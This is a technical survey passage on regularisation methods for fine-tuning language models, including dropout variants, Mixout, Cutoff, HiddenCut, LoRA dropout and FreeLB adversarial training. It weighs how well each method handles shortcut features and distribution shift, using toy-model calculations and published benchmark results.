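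The toy model from the previous section scores a text using a meaning feature and a shortcut feature, which always agree in training. Both features are +1 or −1, so with $p=0.1$ the penalty is one ninth of $w_m^2+w_s^2$.

| Weights $(w_m,w_s)$ | Dropout penalty | Score if the shortcut disappears | Score if the shortcut flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 0.44 | 0 | $-2y$ |
| (1, 1) | 0.22 | $y$ | 0 |
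| (2, 0) | 0.44 | $2y$ | $2y$ |

Dropout favours spreading the weight over both features, but it penalises relying on the meaning alone as much as relying on the shortcut alone. If training runs long enough, the weights end at about (0.95, 0.95) from any starting point. This helps a model that initially relied more on the shortcut, because its predictions when the shortcut flips go from always wrong to tied between the classes. But it hurts a model whose pre-training favoured the meaning. From a start of (1, 0), training without dropout ends at (1.5, 0.5) and the model classifies the shifted data correctly, while dropout slowly removes this advantage.

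At a dropout rate of 0.1, the sum of the weights in the toy model approaches its final value 19 times as fast as the difference between them shrinks. A short fine-tuning run at that rate therefore leaves most of the initial preference in place, whether it was good or bad.

Dropout also makes the model learn less from rare exceptions to the shortcut. If the shortcut fails in 1% of the training examples, training without dropout eventually reaches weights of (2, 0). With dropout, the best weights are about (1.10, 0.79), and the score on flipped data falls from $2y$ to $0.31y$. This is because the dropout penalty applies to every example, and only 1% of them are exceptions.

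Spreading the weight does help if the shortcut disappears instead of flipping. For example, a director's name may predict positive film reviews but never occur in book reviews. A model with weights (1, 1) can still classify the book reviews correctly, while a model with weights (0, 2) cannot, because it relies only on the shortcut. The toy model therefore predicts that dropout helps more with changes of domain than with challenge sets such as HANS, which deliberately reverse the shortcut.

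### Why a transformer can recover a masked unit

Dropout masks each unit independently, so a model can use the redundancy that Chen and colleagues describe to recover a missing unit from its neighbours. Their method, HiddenCut, instead removes whole spans of hidden states.

The penalty formula shows how much redundancy weakens dropout. Suppose that $k$ units hold copies of the same feature and that the model gives each a weight of $w/k$. The penalty for relying on the feature is then

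$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{w^2x^2}{k}$$

If a feature is copied evenly across ten units, dropout adds a tenth of the variance it would add if a single unit carried the feature. At a dropout rate of 0.1, three copies are all dropped together only once in a thousand draws on average. Information can also bypass the mask through the residual connection, because a mask on a layer's output leaves the incoming vector intact.

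Dropout also does not correct the harm that redundancy can do. In the earlier example, with three copies of the shortcut and one of the meaning, dropout lowers each weight only from 0.5 to about 0.49, so the model is still wrong when the shortcut flips. Word overlap is plausibly a shortcut with many copies, because it appears at many tokens at once.

Removing larger pieces is harder to compensate for, but it does not necessarily regularise better. *LoRA Meets Dropout under a Unified Framework* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with LoRA on four GLUE tasks and compared several patterns of masking. The average score was 90.60 with ordinary LoRA, 91.43 when single elements of the hidden states were masked, and 91.37 when spans were masked. Wang and colleagues suggest that masking spans brought no extra benefit because LoRA trains so few weights. The difference between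 the two patterns is much smaller than the variation between runs, and all four tests are in-distribution.

### Two masks and a consistency loss

Dropout trains many masked networks but uses the full network at test time. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *R-Drop*, try to reduce this mismatch by making the masked networks agree with each other. Their method passes each training example through the model twice with different masks, which gives two predicted distributions, $P_1$ and $P_2$. The loss for an example with correct label $y$ is

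$$-\log P_1(y)-\log P_2(y)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(P_1\|P_2)+\mathrm{KL}(P_2\|P_1)\Big]$$

The first two terms are the ordinary cross-entropy losses, and the third is a consistency loss with strength $\alpha$. For predictions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), the third term is $0.27\alpha$. R-Drop puts two copies of each example in the same batch, so each step takes more compute. Training also takes more steps to converge.

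On the development sets of eight GLUE tasks, which are in-distribution, R-Drop raised the average score of BERT-base from 82.85 to 84.06 and that of RoBERTa-large from 88.93 to 89.73. The largest gain for BERT-base was on RTE, from 68.2% to 71.1%, but this is about the size of the standard deviation between runs that Vernikos and colleagues measured for BERT on the same dataset. The fact that both models improved on all eight tasks is more convincing.

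The toy model gives little reason to expect more from R-Drop than from ordinary dropout when a shortcut flips. Two masked networks can agree perfectly while both rely on the shortcut. If the squared difference between the two scores replaces the KL divergence, R-Drop on average multiplies the dropout penalty by $1+\alpha$. With $\alpha=1$ and $p=0.1$, training ends at (0.90, 0.90) instead of (0.95, 0.95), and the model still favors neither answer when the shortcut flips.

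### Reverting to the pre-trained weights

The penalty in ordinary dropout pulls weights towards zero. That suits a network trained from scratch, whose weights start near zero. But a pre-trained model's weights are often far from zero, and they encode what it learned in pre-training. Lee and colleagues therefore designed Mixout, which picks units at random, as dropout does, and temporarily resets their outgoing weights to the pre-trained values. It then corrects for the average, much as dropout does by rescaling.

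If $u_j$ is the pre-trained value of weight $w_j$, the expected squared loss of a linear model becomes

$$(t-f)^2+\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j (w_j-u_j)^2x_j^2$$

Ordinary dropout is the special case of Mixout in which every $u_j$ is zero. In the toy model, Mixout with $p=0.1$ turns pre-trained weights of (1, 0) into (1.47, 0.47), which still get flipped data right. It turns pre-trained weights of (0, 1) into (0.47, 1.47), which get flipped data wrong. Mixout preserves whatever preference the model had from pre-training, so its value on shifted data depends on how good the pre-training was.

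Lee and colleagues tested the effect on a small image network trained on one set of handwritten digits and fine-tuned on another. As $p$ increased, dropout moved the weights further from their pre-trained values and Mixout kept them closer. Accuracy on the first set fell from 99.2% before fine-tuning to about 72% with Mixout and lower still with dropout, so Mixout reduced the forgetting but was far from preventing it.

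In their language experiments, they fine-tuned BERT-large on RTE and three other small GLUE tasks on which its training was known to be unstable. Mixout reduced the number of runs that ended at chance level and raised the average development score on all four tasks. It also worked over a wider range of $p$ than dropout. These results are again in-distribution, and the higher averages could come simply from fewer failed runs.

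Mixout cannot protect the model from the random classifier head that Kumar and colleagues blame for distorting pre-trained features, because a new head has no pre-trained weights to revert to. It can only limit how much the layers below the head change in response.

### Masking what the model relies on most

Independent masks drop units regardless of how much each one matters to the prediction. *AD-DROP* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) instead uses attribution scores to choose what to drop. It first runs the model normally and computes a score for each attention position (a link from one token to another), estimating how much that link contributed to the prediction. It then drops some of the high-scoring links, runs the model again and updates the weights from the second prediction.

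AD-Drop grew out of an experiment in which dropping low-scoring positions sped up training and increased the risk of overfitting. A plausible explanation is that removing unimportant links leaves the model free to rely on its dominant pattern. Dropping too many important links, however, may leave too little information to find the right label, so training alternates between AD-Drop and ordinary fine-tuning. The experiments covered BERT, RoBERTa and other models, and the test sets included two challenge sets, HANS and a multilingual version of PAWS.

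Targeted masking also partly solves the redundancy problem, since it can remove several strong links at once. But a strong link is not necessarily a shortcut. In the toy model, a method that always masks the dominant feature would mask the shortcut at (0.5, 1.5), forcing the weight on the meaning to grow. At (1.5, 0.5), it would mask the meaning and make the model learn the shortcut.

*Beyond ID Bias* applies a similar idea to images. Its method, PCA Dropout, suppresses the directions in which the features of the fine-tuning data vary most. It gave better OOD results than random dropout on two image datasets. The experiments used models based on CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions, and included no text classification.

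### Dropping 90% of the last hidden layer

In *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout*, Zhang and Bottou (2024) use random masks but raise the dropout rate to about 90%, and they apply dropout only to the vector that the final classifier takes as input. They argue that ordinary training keeps a feature only if it reduces the training error beyond what all the other features already achieve. Training therefore discards a redundant feature, even though it might be the one that still works after the distribution changes. With 90% of the features missing at each step, the classifier must learn to use many different subsets of them.

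Zhang and Bottou ran all of their experiments on image models that others had designed for object recognition. They fine-tuned these models on four datasets, each of which has four parts with the same labels but different kinds of images, such as photographs and sketches. They trained on three parts, tested on the fourth, and chose the training settings by in-distribution accuracy. The table gives the average OOD accuracy over the four datasets.

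| Model | Pre-training | Plain fine-tuning | With 90% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | simple procedure | 70.0% | 70.6% |
| ResNet50 | heavily augmented images | 72.0% | 74.0% |
| ViT-L-16, a transformer | heavily augmented images | 70.5% | 71.4% |

For the second ResNet50, a single model with very large dropout did better than the best way of averaging several fine-tuned models, which reached 72.9%. The exact dropout rate was not critical, as a rate of 50% gave an average of 73.3% and a rate of 95% gave 73.5%.

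Dropout helped more when the pre-training had been richer. With no pre-training, the best dropout rate on the one dataset Zhang and Bottou tested was close to zero, and rates above 50% reduced both ID and OOD accuracy. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly selects among existing features, which is possible even when most of them are missing, unlike creating new ones. Pre-training also mattered more than dropout. The ResNet50 with richer pre-training scored 72.0% after plain fine-tuning, higher than the other ResNet50 scored with very large dropout.

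The paper's motivating example is a shift in which some features go missing and are replaced by zeros, which is the case where spreading the weight helps in the toy model. The image tests are consistent with that reasoning, but they provide little evidence about performance on a challenge set in which the dominant feature points to the wrong label. BERT's layers, like those of the image models, pass earlier features on towards the classifier. This similarity makes the method worth trying on text, but the paper's results cannot show whether it works there.

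### Dropout inside LoRA

In LoRA, dropout acts on the trained correction rather than on the whole network, so it has a different effect. Suppose that the mask falls between the two small matrices, after $A$ and before $B$. For squared loss, leaving out LoRA's scaling constant, the added penalty is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\|b_i\|^2\,(a_i\cdot x)^2$$

where $a_i$ is a row of $A$ and $b_i$ the matching column of $B$. The penalty is zero when the correction is zero, and the model is then exactly the pre-trained one. In LoRA, a pull towards zero is therefore a pull towards the pre-trained model, which is what Mixout has to arrange by design.

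In *ALLoRA*, Huang and Balestriero (2024) derive a penalty of this form and argue that it helps little in a short fine-tuning run. The formula describes an average over many masks, and the noise around that average shrinks only with the square root of the number of steps. Dropout also slows the growth of $B$, which starts at zero and must grow before the correction has any effect. In a small experiment on handwritten digits, changing the dropout rate altered the final size of $A$ by about 30% and of $B$ by more than 500%.

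They tested the argument by fine-tuning Qwen2-0.5B, a generative model with half a billion weights, to predict a person's occupation from a short biography. The accuracies are averages of three runs.

| Dropout rate | After 3 passes | After 10 passes | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.92% | 78.00% | 79.81% (pass 6) |
| 0.05 | 77.96% | 79.95% | 80.27% (pass 8) |
| 0.2 | 77.44% | 80.77% | 80.78% (pass 9) |
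| 0.4 | 77.22% | 80.65% | 80.65% (pass 10) |

After three passes through the training data, dropout made almost no difference or slightly reduced accuracy. After ten, the model with a dropout rate of 0.2 was 2.8 points more accurate than the one without dropout. But the model without dropout had peaked at the sixth pass and then begun to overfit, so stopping it there would have cut the difference to about one point.

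Small dropout rates also made little difference in larger models. Huang and Balestriero trained three LLaMA models with 7 to 8 billion weights on commonsense questions, using their own variant of LoRA. Adding dropout at a rate of 0.05 raised or lowered the average accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

Lin, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Dropout as a Sparsity Regularizer for Overfitting Control*, report larger gains from a stronger method. They drop whole columns of $A$ and rows of $B$, which sets many entries of the correction to zero but leaves its rank unchanged. An entry becomes zero if either mask removes it, so at a dropout rate of $p$ the share set to zero is $2p-p^2$, or 19% when $p$ is 0.1. The method averages the loss over several masks at each training step. It also keeps dropout on at test time and averages the predictions of several masked models.

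With DeBERTaV3-base, a later relative of BERT, the average score on eight GLUE tasks rose from 88.50 to 89.54 over five seeds. Lin and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on two tasks, where averaging predictions at test time added to the gain from training with dropout, but averaging without training on masks did worse than using no dropout at all. The extra masks also slow training and testing.

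Lin and colleagues also come closest to testing LoRA dropout on shifted data. They trained LLaMA2-7B on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with answers, and tested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The original model scored 40.79%, ordinary LoRA 40.61% and LoRA with their method 42.47%. They attribute the small drop under ordinary LoRA to overfitting to a training set that differs from the test, but a drop of 0.18 points is weak evidence for this. MMLU also measures knowledge across many subjects, so the comparison differs from training and testing on separate datasets for the same task.

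Xie, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *FedLoDrop*, extend the method to federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Besides regularising the model, dropout reduces how much each device has to send, because it sends only the parts of the matrices that the mask kept. According to their error bound, a higher dropout rate narrows the gap between training and test error but raises the training error, so too high a rate leaves the model underfitted. They evaluated RoBERTa-large on GLUE and a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model on MMLU.

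### Dropout in current large models

Dropout has become less common in pre-training. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained BERT and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights, for a single pass over the data. The models did better on later tasks, including MNLI, when pre-training used no dropout. A model trained on each text only once has little opportunity to overfit, so it gains little from a regulariser. This reasoning does not apply to fine-tuning, which often repeats a small dataset several times.

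Papers differ somewhat on how widely dropout is still used. *Phase Diagram of Dropout* describes it as still in use for large models, but the examples it cites date from 2017 to 2022. *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) describes it as out of favour and often disabled in models such as Qwen2.5, because the amount of training data now provides the regularisation. Its method turns dropout back on during fine-tuning, but to add random variation to the model's internal reasoning rather than to regularise it.

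Dropout is optional in instruction tuning with LoRA, and the experiments above give no firm basis for using it to improve performance on shifted data. Huang and Balestriero's results suggest that the best dropout rate depends on the length of training, but they measured it on in-distribution data. Apart from the MMLU comparisons, none of these LoRA experiments tests a fine-tuned model on data from another source, and none uses a challenge set such as HANS.

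## Removing whole spans: Cutoff and HiddenCut

Cutoff and HiddenCut remove larger pieces than ordinary dropout, usually the whole vectors of several adjacent tokens, because a transformer can often recover the single numbers that ordinary dropout removes. Cutoff removes these vectors from the input embeddings, and HiddenCut removes them from the hidden states inside the network.

### Cutoff

A sentence enters the model as a table of embeddings, with one row per token and one column per dimension. *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Data Augmentation Approach for Natural Language Understanding* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) describes training on extra copies of each sentence in which part of this table is set to zero. Token cutoff zeroes random rows, feature cutoff zeroes random columns, and span cutoff zeroes a block of adjacent rows. Zeroing a row also removes the token's position vector, so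 the row contains no information about the token.

Span cutoff has one main setting, the share $\alpha$ of the sentence to remove. In a sentence of $L$ tokens, the removed span covers $\lfloor\alpha L\rfloor$ tokens, and every possible starting position is equally likely. The altered copy keeps the original label. For example, one positive sentence describes actors with "so much charisma" that people would be "happy to listen" to them read the phone book. If "so much charisma" is removed, "happy to listen" still signals a positive opinion.

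For an original $x$ with label $y$ and $N$ cut copies $x_1,\dots,x_N$, the loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y)+\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{CE}(x_i,y)+\frac{\eta}{N+1}\sum_{i=0}^{N}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p)$$

CE is cross-entropy, $p_0$ is the prediction for the original, $p_i$ is the prediction for copy $i$, and $\bar p$ is the average of all these predictions. The last sum, a Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, is the consistency loss. For predictions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), this loss is $0.063\eta$.

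Most of the benefit seems to come from the copies. RoBERTa-base scored 87.6% on MNLI with vanilla fine-tuning, 88.21% with span cutoff but no consistency loss, and 88.36% with span cutoff and the best setting of $\eta$.

Shen and colleagues justify the consistency loss with a result from multi-view learning, which uses different sets of features for the same example. They state that the error rate of either prediction is at most the rate at which the two predictions disagree. This can't hold without further conditions, because two predictions can agree and both be wrong. The views would have to be nearly independent given the label, but with $\alpha=0.1$ two cut copies share at least 80% of their tokens. As with R-Drop, the two predictions can agree while both rely on a shortcut.

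### When the missing span carries the label

If span cutoff removes "no" from the review "There is no reason at all to watch this film", the rest reads as a recommendation, but the copy still has the label "negative". Training on this copy teaches the model to label a recommendation as negative.

Longer spans make this more likely. With $\alpha=0.4$, a ten-word sentence has seven possible four-word spans, and each of the four middle words falls in four of them. Shen and colleagues found that span cutoff did best on MNLI at a ratio of 0.1, token cutoff at 0.15 and feature cutoff at 0.2. They suggest that larger ratios help less because the label no longer fits.

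Removing text can also reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut. In inference data, "never" predicts "contradiction", so training on a copy without "never" makes the model use other evidence. In the toy model with a meaning feature and a shortcut, suppose every example gets one copy that lacks one of the two features, chosen with equal probability. The weights then end at (1.2, 1.2) from any starting point, so the copies, like ordinary dropout, help if the shortcut disappears but not if it flips. They balance the weights sooner than dropout does, though. The sum of the weights settles only 5 times as fast as their difference shrinks, compared with 19 times for dropout at a rate of 0.1.

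Word overlap is harder to disrupt. If every word of a hypothesis appears in the premise, removing a tenth of the tokens leaves most of the overlap in place. Deletion also cannot turn an "entailment" pair into one of the rare exceptions that contradict the shortcut of predicting entailment from overlap, so there is little reason to expect span removal to improve performance on HANS much.

### HiddenCut step by step

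HiddenCut, which Chen and colleagues published a year after Cutoff, changes both where the removal happens and how it chooses the span. Its forward pass for a cut copy repeats these steps after each layer:

1. Compute how much attention each token receives. If $P^{(k)}_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ in head $k$, and there are $K$ heads, the score of token $j$ is

$$a_j=\frac{1}{KL}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{L}P^{(k)}_{ij}$$

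2. Keep the $\beta L$ tokens with the highest scores as candidates, and pick one of them at random as the start of the span.
3. Set the hidden states of $\alpha L$ adjacent tokens to zero, beginning with the start token.
4. Change the attention mask so that other tokens can't attend to the span.

The last step is necessary because a zero vector would still receive attention. If we ignore bias terms, its key has a dot product of zero with every query, and softmax turns a score of zero into a positive weight. If two other tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the zeroed token would receive 9% of the attention. The mask replaces its score with minus infinity, so its weight becomes zero and the other two weights sum to one.

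The full objective combines three losses:

$$\mathcal L=\underbrace{\mathrm{CE}(p_0,y)}_{\text{original}}+\gamma\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{CE}(p_i,y)}_{\text{cut copies}}+\eta\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p)}_{\text{consistency}}$$

Here $p_0$ is the prediction from the intact network, $p_i$ is a prediction with spans removed, and $\bar p$ is again the average. At test time the model runs once, with nothing removed.

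Shen and colleagues designed Cutoff to remove spans from the input embeddings because, after one layer of self-attention, every hidden state can contain information from every token, so only a cut at the input is certain to remove that information. HiddenCut cuts the hidden states instead, which leaves some of the information in place. The example is then more likely to keep its correct label, but any shortcuts in it are also more likely to survive.

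### A ten-word example

Suppose that HiddenCut processes the same review with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.4$, and that each word is one token. The attention scores below are invented, and they sum to one because each token distributes a total weight of one.

| There | is | no | reason | at | all | to | watch | this | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.22** | **0.18** | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.04 | **0.15** | 0.06 | **0.12** |

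The candidate set has $0.4\times10=4$ words: "no", "reason", "watch" and "film". The span has $0.1\times10=1$ word. If the draw picks "watch", HiddenCut sets all 768 numbers in its hidden state to zero and hides that position from the other words. The loss penalises the model if it no longer predicts "negative".

If the method removes "no", the effect depends on the layer. After a few layers, the hidden state of "reason" may already encode the negation, so the model can still get the answer right. In an early layer, the negation may be lost. Attention-based sampling gives "no" a one-in-four chance of removal, compared with one in ten under random sampling, because it is designed to target the words that seem to matter most, which are often the words that determine the label.

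### GLUE results

The table compares scores for RoBERTa-base on the GLUE development sets. ALUM is an adversarial method that adds noise to the embeddings. The CoLA task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and its score is a correlation multiplied by 100. The average covers eight tasks.

| Method | MNLI | SST-2 | RTE | CoLA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 87.6 | 94.8 | 78.7 | 63.6 | 86.3 |
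| ALUM | 88.1 | 95.3 | 80.2 | 63.6 | 86.8 |
| Span Cutoff | 88.4 | 95.4 | 82.3 | 64.7 | 87.3 |
| HiddenCut | 88.2 | 95.8 | 83.4 | 66.2 | 87.8 |

Token cutoff and feature cutoff both averaged 87.0, so removing spans instead of scattered tokens raised the average by 0.3 points. HiddenCut added another 0.5 on average but scored slightly lower than Span Cutoff on MNLI, the largest dataset. RTE and CoLA, which are much smaller, account for over 60% of HiddenCut's gain over vanilla fine-tuning. RTE's development set has only 277 pairs, so the 4.7-point gain there amounts to 13 more pairs classified correctly.

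The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Yang and colleagues, who developed AD-Drop, got an average of 86.69 from their own vanilla RoBERTa-base, which would reduce HiddenCut's advantage from 1.5 points to 1.1. Their results are also a reason for caution about development scores in general, because AD-Drop raised RoBERTa-base's average by 1.29 points on the development sets but only 0.62 on the test sets.

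### Ablations on SST-2 and MNLI

Chen and colleagues compared three ways of choosing where a span starts, to see how much that choice affects accuracy on SST-2. Accuracy was 95.8% when they sampled from the most attended tokens, 95.4% when they sampled at random and 94.6% when they excluded the most attended tokens.

The ranking fits their argument, but the differences are small. SST-2's development set has 872 sentences, so attention sampling classified about three more sentences correctly than random sampling, and about ten more than sampling outside the attended set. Vanilla fine-tuning scored 94.8%, so removing the least attended words brought no benefit. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that dropping unimportant attention links encourages overfitting.

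On MNLI, accuracy was 88.23% with $\alpha=0.1$ and 87.64% with $\alpha=0.4$, which was no better than vanilla fine-tuning. The loss of label information would explain this, but such incomplete copies might also be hard to learn from even when their labels are still correct.

Both ablations use in-distribution data, so they don't show which part of HiddenCut helps on shifted data. Chen and colleagues report consistently better results on five out-of-distribution test sets, but only for the complete method. A larger $\alpha$ or a different way of choosing spans could lower accuracy on SST-2 or MNLI and still make the model rely less on a shortcut. Chen and colleagues chose settings by in-distribution accuracy, so they would have missed such an improvement.

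### Attention as a measure of importance

HiddenCut assumes that the tokens with the most attention are the most informative. Yang and colleagues cite research concluding that attention weights do not faithfully explain a model's predictions. A token may receive a lot of attention even though its value vector contributes little to the result. In deeper layers, hidden states mix information from many tokens, so attention to a position is not necessarily attention to the word originally at that position.

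Yang and colleagues ran a more direct test with AD-Drop, comparing different ways of choosing which attention links to drop. The table shows their development scores averaged over CoLA, RTE and two other small GLUE tasks.

| How the method chose links | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| No AD-Drop | 76.5 | 81.5 |
| Random | 78.7 | 83.1 |
| Attention weights | 79.1 | 82.8 |
| Gradients | 79.7 | 83.6 |

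Using attention weights to choose which links to drop worked slightly better than choosing at random for BERT and slightly worse for RoBERTa, the model used in the HiddenCut experiments. Gradients, which measure how strongly the prediction responds to a change in each link, worked best for both models. But random dropping already produced most of the gain. AD-Drop removes links rather than hidden states, so these results don't establish whether attention weights help HiddenCut, but they give little reason to think its gains come from them.

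*MASKER*, a text-classification method, offers better evidence for attention. Moon, Mo and colleagues first train a classifier and add up the attention each word receives across the training set. They take the words with the highest totals as keywords. They then hide some of these keywords and train the model to reconstruct the hidden words from the surrounding text.

Moon and colleagues compared ways of choosing keywords on a task of recognising product reviews that belong to none of the training categories, where guessing scores 50 and perfect separation scores 100. The classifier scored 80.6 without MASKER. With reconstruction, it scored 83.3 when keywords were chosen by attention, 81.3 when they were chosen by word frequency and 80.5 when they were chosen at random. Attention summed over thousands of reviews may be a more reliable measure than attention in one sentence.

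The same research also raises a doubt about Cutoff and HiddenCut. Moon and colleagues got worse results when they trained on keyword-masked copies with the original labels than when they trained the model to reconstruct the masked keywords. If a text has lost its most informative words, it may be better to train the model to recover them than to predict the original label.

### The cost of the extra copies

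Choosing what to remove takes little computation in both methods. Cutoff needs only random numbers, and HiddenCut uses attention weights that the model computes anyway. But the model still has to process the altered copies, which takes additional computation. Shen and colleagues present Cutoff as an efficient alternative to adversarial training, and their conclusion describes the process as needing no additional computation, which is true only of choosing what to remove.

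Shen and colleagues count two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights, for Cutoff with one copy per example. An adversarial method with $T$ search steps needs $1+T$ of each. However, if Cutoff's single backward pass covers both the original and the copy, it takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one. Cutoff then needs about as much computation per training step as an adversarial method with $T=1$, and saves computation only compared with methods that use more search steps.

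In their experiments on dropout in LoRA, Wang and colleagues tested a similar scheme that ran each example through the model twice but computed the weight changes from only one of the passes. Training took about 50% longer. Removing a span doesn't reduce HiddenCut's computation if the method fills the positions with zeros rather than shortening the sequence.

### Later tests and extensions

Chen and colleagues released their code, but the closest follow-up studies do not repeat their experiments. Yang and colleagues copied HiddenCut's published GLUE scores into their comparison. Wang and colleagues implemented a version for LoRA that drops positions at random instead of using attention-based sampling. The evidence for the original method's advantage therefore still comes mainly from the original paper.

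*An Empirical Survey of Data Augmentation for Limited Data Learning in NLP* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2021) also tested Cutoff with very little data, fine-tuning BERT-base on ten labelled examples per class with three different samples of the data. Two of the survey's authors also worked on HiddenCut. Cutoff raised average accuracy on five of the eleven datasets and lowered the average score on the other six. Accuracy on SST-2 rose from 60.5% to 63.5%, but the 95% confidence interval for the lower figure was ±13 points. Several of the inference scores were close to chance with or without Cutoff, so the experiment could hardly have detected a small benefit.

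Wang and colleagues also tested the consistency loss in the LoRA experiments, where masking whole spans did no better than masking single elements. RoBERTa-large averaged 91.78 on four GLUE tasks when they combined element-wise masking of hidden states with a method that hides tokens from attention. Adding a JS loss like HiddenCut's left the average almost unchanged at 91.77, while the two-way KL loss from Liang and colleagues' R-Drop raised it to 92.01. Wang and colleagues again suggest that LoRA's small number of trainable weights is one reason the JS loss did not help.

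When Wang and colleagues applied these kinds of dropout to every layer of generative models, performance improved little or fell, and it was very sensitive to the dropout rate. They suspect that noise from early layers grows as it passes through later ones. Applying dropout only in the second half of the layers restored the gains.

They also ran one test with a form of domain shift. They trained GPT2-Medium to turn lists of facts into sentences, then tested it separately on categories of facts that appeared in the training data and categories that did not. BLEU measures how closely the output matches human-written sentences, on a scale from 0 to 100.

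| Training method | Seen categories | Unseen categories |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 64.2 | 27.7 |
| LoRA | 62.3 | 45.5 |
| LoRA with HiddenCut | 62.4 | 46.1 |

Wang and colleagues' version of HiddenCut improved results by 0.6 points on unseen categories and 0.1 points on seen ones. The larger gain is nearly three times the standard deviation over the three runs, so it may well be real. But it is small compared with the almost 18-point difference between full fine-tuning and LoRA on the same unseen categories.

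## Adversarial training: worst-case noise in the embeddings

Adversarial training shifts a text's embeddings slightly in the direction that most increases the model's loss. It keeps the whole text, whereas Cutoff and HiddenCut delete part of it.

In image classification, adversarial training protects a model against attacks but usually makes it less accurate on ordinary images. *FreeLB* cites accuracy losses of up to 10% and 15% on two standard image datasets. Language models trained this way tend to become more accurate on unaltered text, so researchers use the method as a regulariser.

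### Why the noise goes into the embeddings

Let $X$ be the table of a text's token embeddings. Adversarial fine-tuning looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(X,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

This is the objective of Mądry and colleagues, with the permitted changes limited to perturbations $\delta$ whose length $\|\delta\|$ is at most $\epsilon$. The perturbation has one entry for each number in $X$, or 7,680 entries for ten tokens in BERT-base. Its length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

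A word cannot be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, give the example of the word "robust". An algorithm can change one of its letters or replace it with a near-synonym, but neither edit is sure to raise the loss. Searching for an edit that does takes a lot of computation. With five candidate replacements for each of ten words, a sentence has $6^{10}$ possible versions, or about 60 million. Some of these would also change the correct label.

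Embeddings are continuous, so a gradient directly gives the direction of the small shift that raises the loss fastest. The shifted vectors usually match no real word, which is acceptable if the aim is to train the model rather than to produce an attack. FreeLB shifts only the word vectors, not the position vectors.

*FreeLB* describes this kind of perturbation as strictly stronger than editing the text, because it can reach vectors that no word has. That would be true if the perturbation's length were not limited to $\epsilon$, but replacing a word can move its vector by more than that.

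### One projected-gradient step

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so the usual method takes a few steps uphill:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\!\left(\delta_t+\alpha\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|}\right)$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation. Dividing $g_t$ by its length keeps only its direction, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If the updated perturbation is longer than $\epsilon$, the projection $\Pi$ shrinks it to length $\epsilon$.

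The toy model with a meaning feature and a shortcut can illustrate two such steps. Suppose training is unfinished and the weights are (0.6, 0.8). For an example with both features equal to 1, the score is 1.4, the target is 2 and the squared loss is 0.36. The gradient of the loss with respect to the features points along (−0.6, −0.8), because lowering either feature moves the score further below the target.

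With $\epsilon=0.2$ and $\alpha=0.15$, the first step from zero gives $\delta=(-0.09,-0.12)$, which has length 0.15. The second gives $(-0.18,-0.24)$, which has length 0.3, so the projection shrinks it to $(-0.12,-0.16)$. The score is now 1.2 and the loss is 0.64. Training then adjusts the weights to lower this larger loss.

### FreeLB's loop

Ordinary projected-gradient training, or PGD, uses the gradient of the weights only at the final perturbation. But every backward pass that computes a gradient for $\delta$ can also compute one for the weights at almost no extra cost. FreeLB, short for "free large-batch", keeps these gradients. For each batch it does the following:

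1. Draw a dropout mask and a random starting perturbation $\delta_0$.
2. Run the model on $X+\delta_t$, and compute the gradients of the loss for the weights and for the perturbation.
3. Add $1/K$ of the weight gradient to a running total, without changing the weights.
4. Move the perturbation by one projected-gradient step.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been $K$ passes, with the same dropout mask throughout.
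6. Update the weights once, using the total.

The weights therefore move along the average gradient

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),y\big)$$

This is like training on a batch $K$ times as large, in which each example appears with $K$ different perturbations.

The sum begins at the random start and stops before the last perturbation, which FreeLB computes but never uses. On the four largest GLUE tasks, $K$ was 2, so half of each update came from purely random noise. The random start has a length of about $\epsilon/\sqrt3$. On MNLI, where $\epsilon$ was 0.2, that is about 0.12, which is longer than the single adversarial step that followed ($\alpha = 0.1$).

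FreeLB holds the dropout mask fixed because a new mask creates a slightly different network, and a step that raises the loss of one network may raise the loss of the next one less. The table shows median development scores for RoBERTa-large over five runs with $K=3$. MRPC is a small paraphrase dataset.

| Task | Vanilla | FreeLB, new mask at each step | FreeLB, one mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 85.6 | 87.1 | 88.1 |
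| CoLA | 67.6 | 69.3 | 71.1 |
| MRPC | 90.7 | 90.9 | 91.4 |

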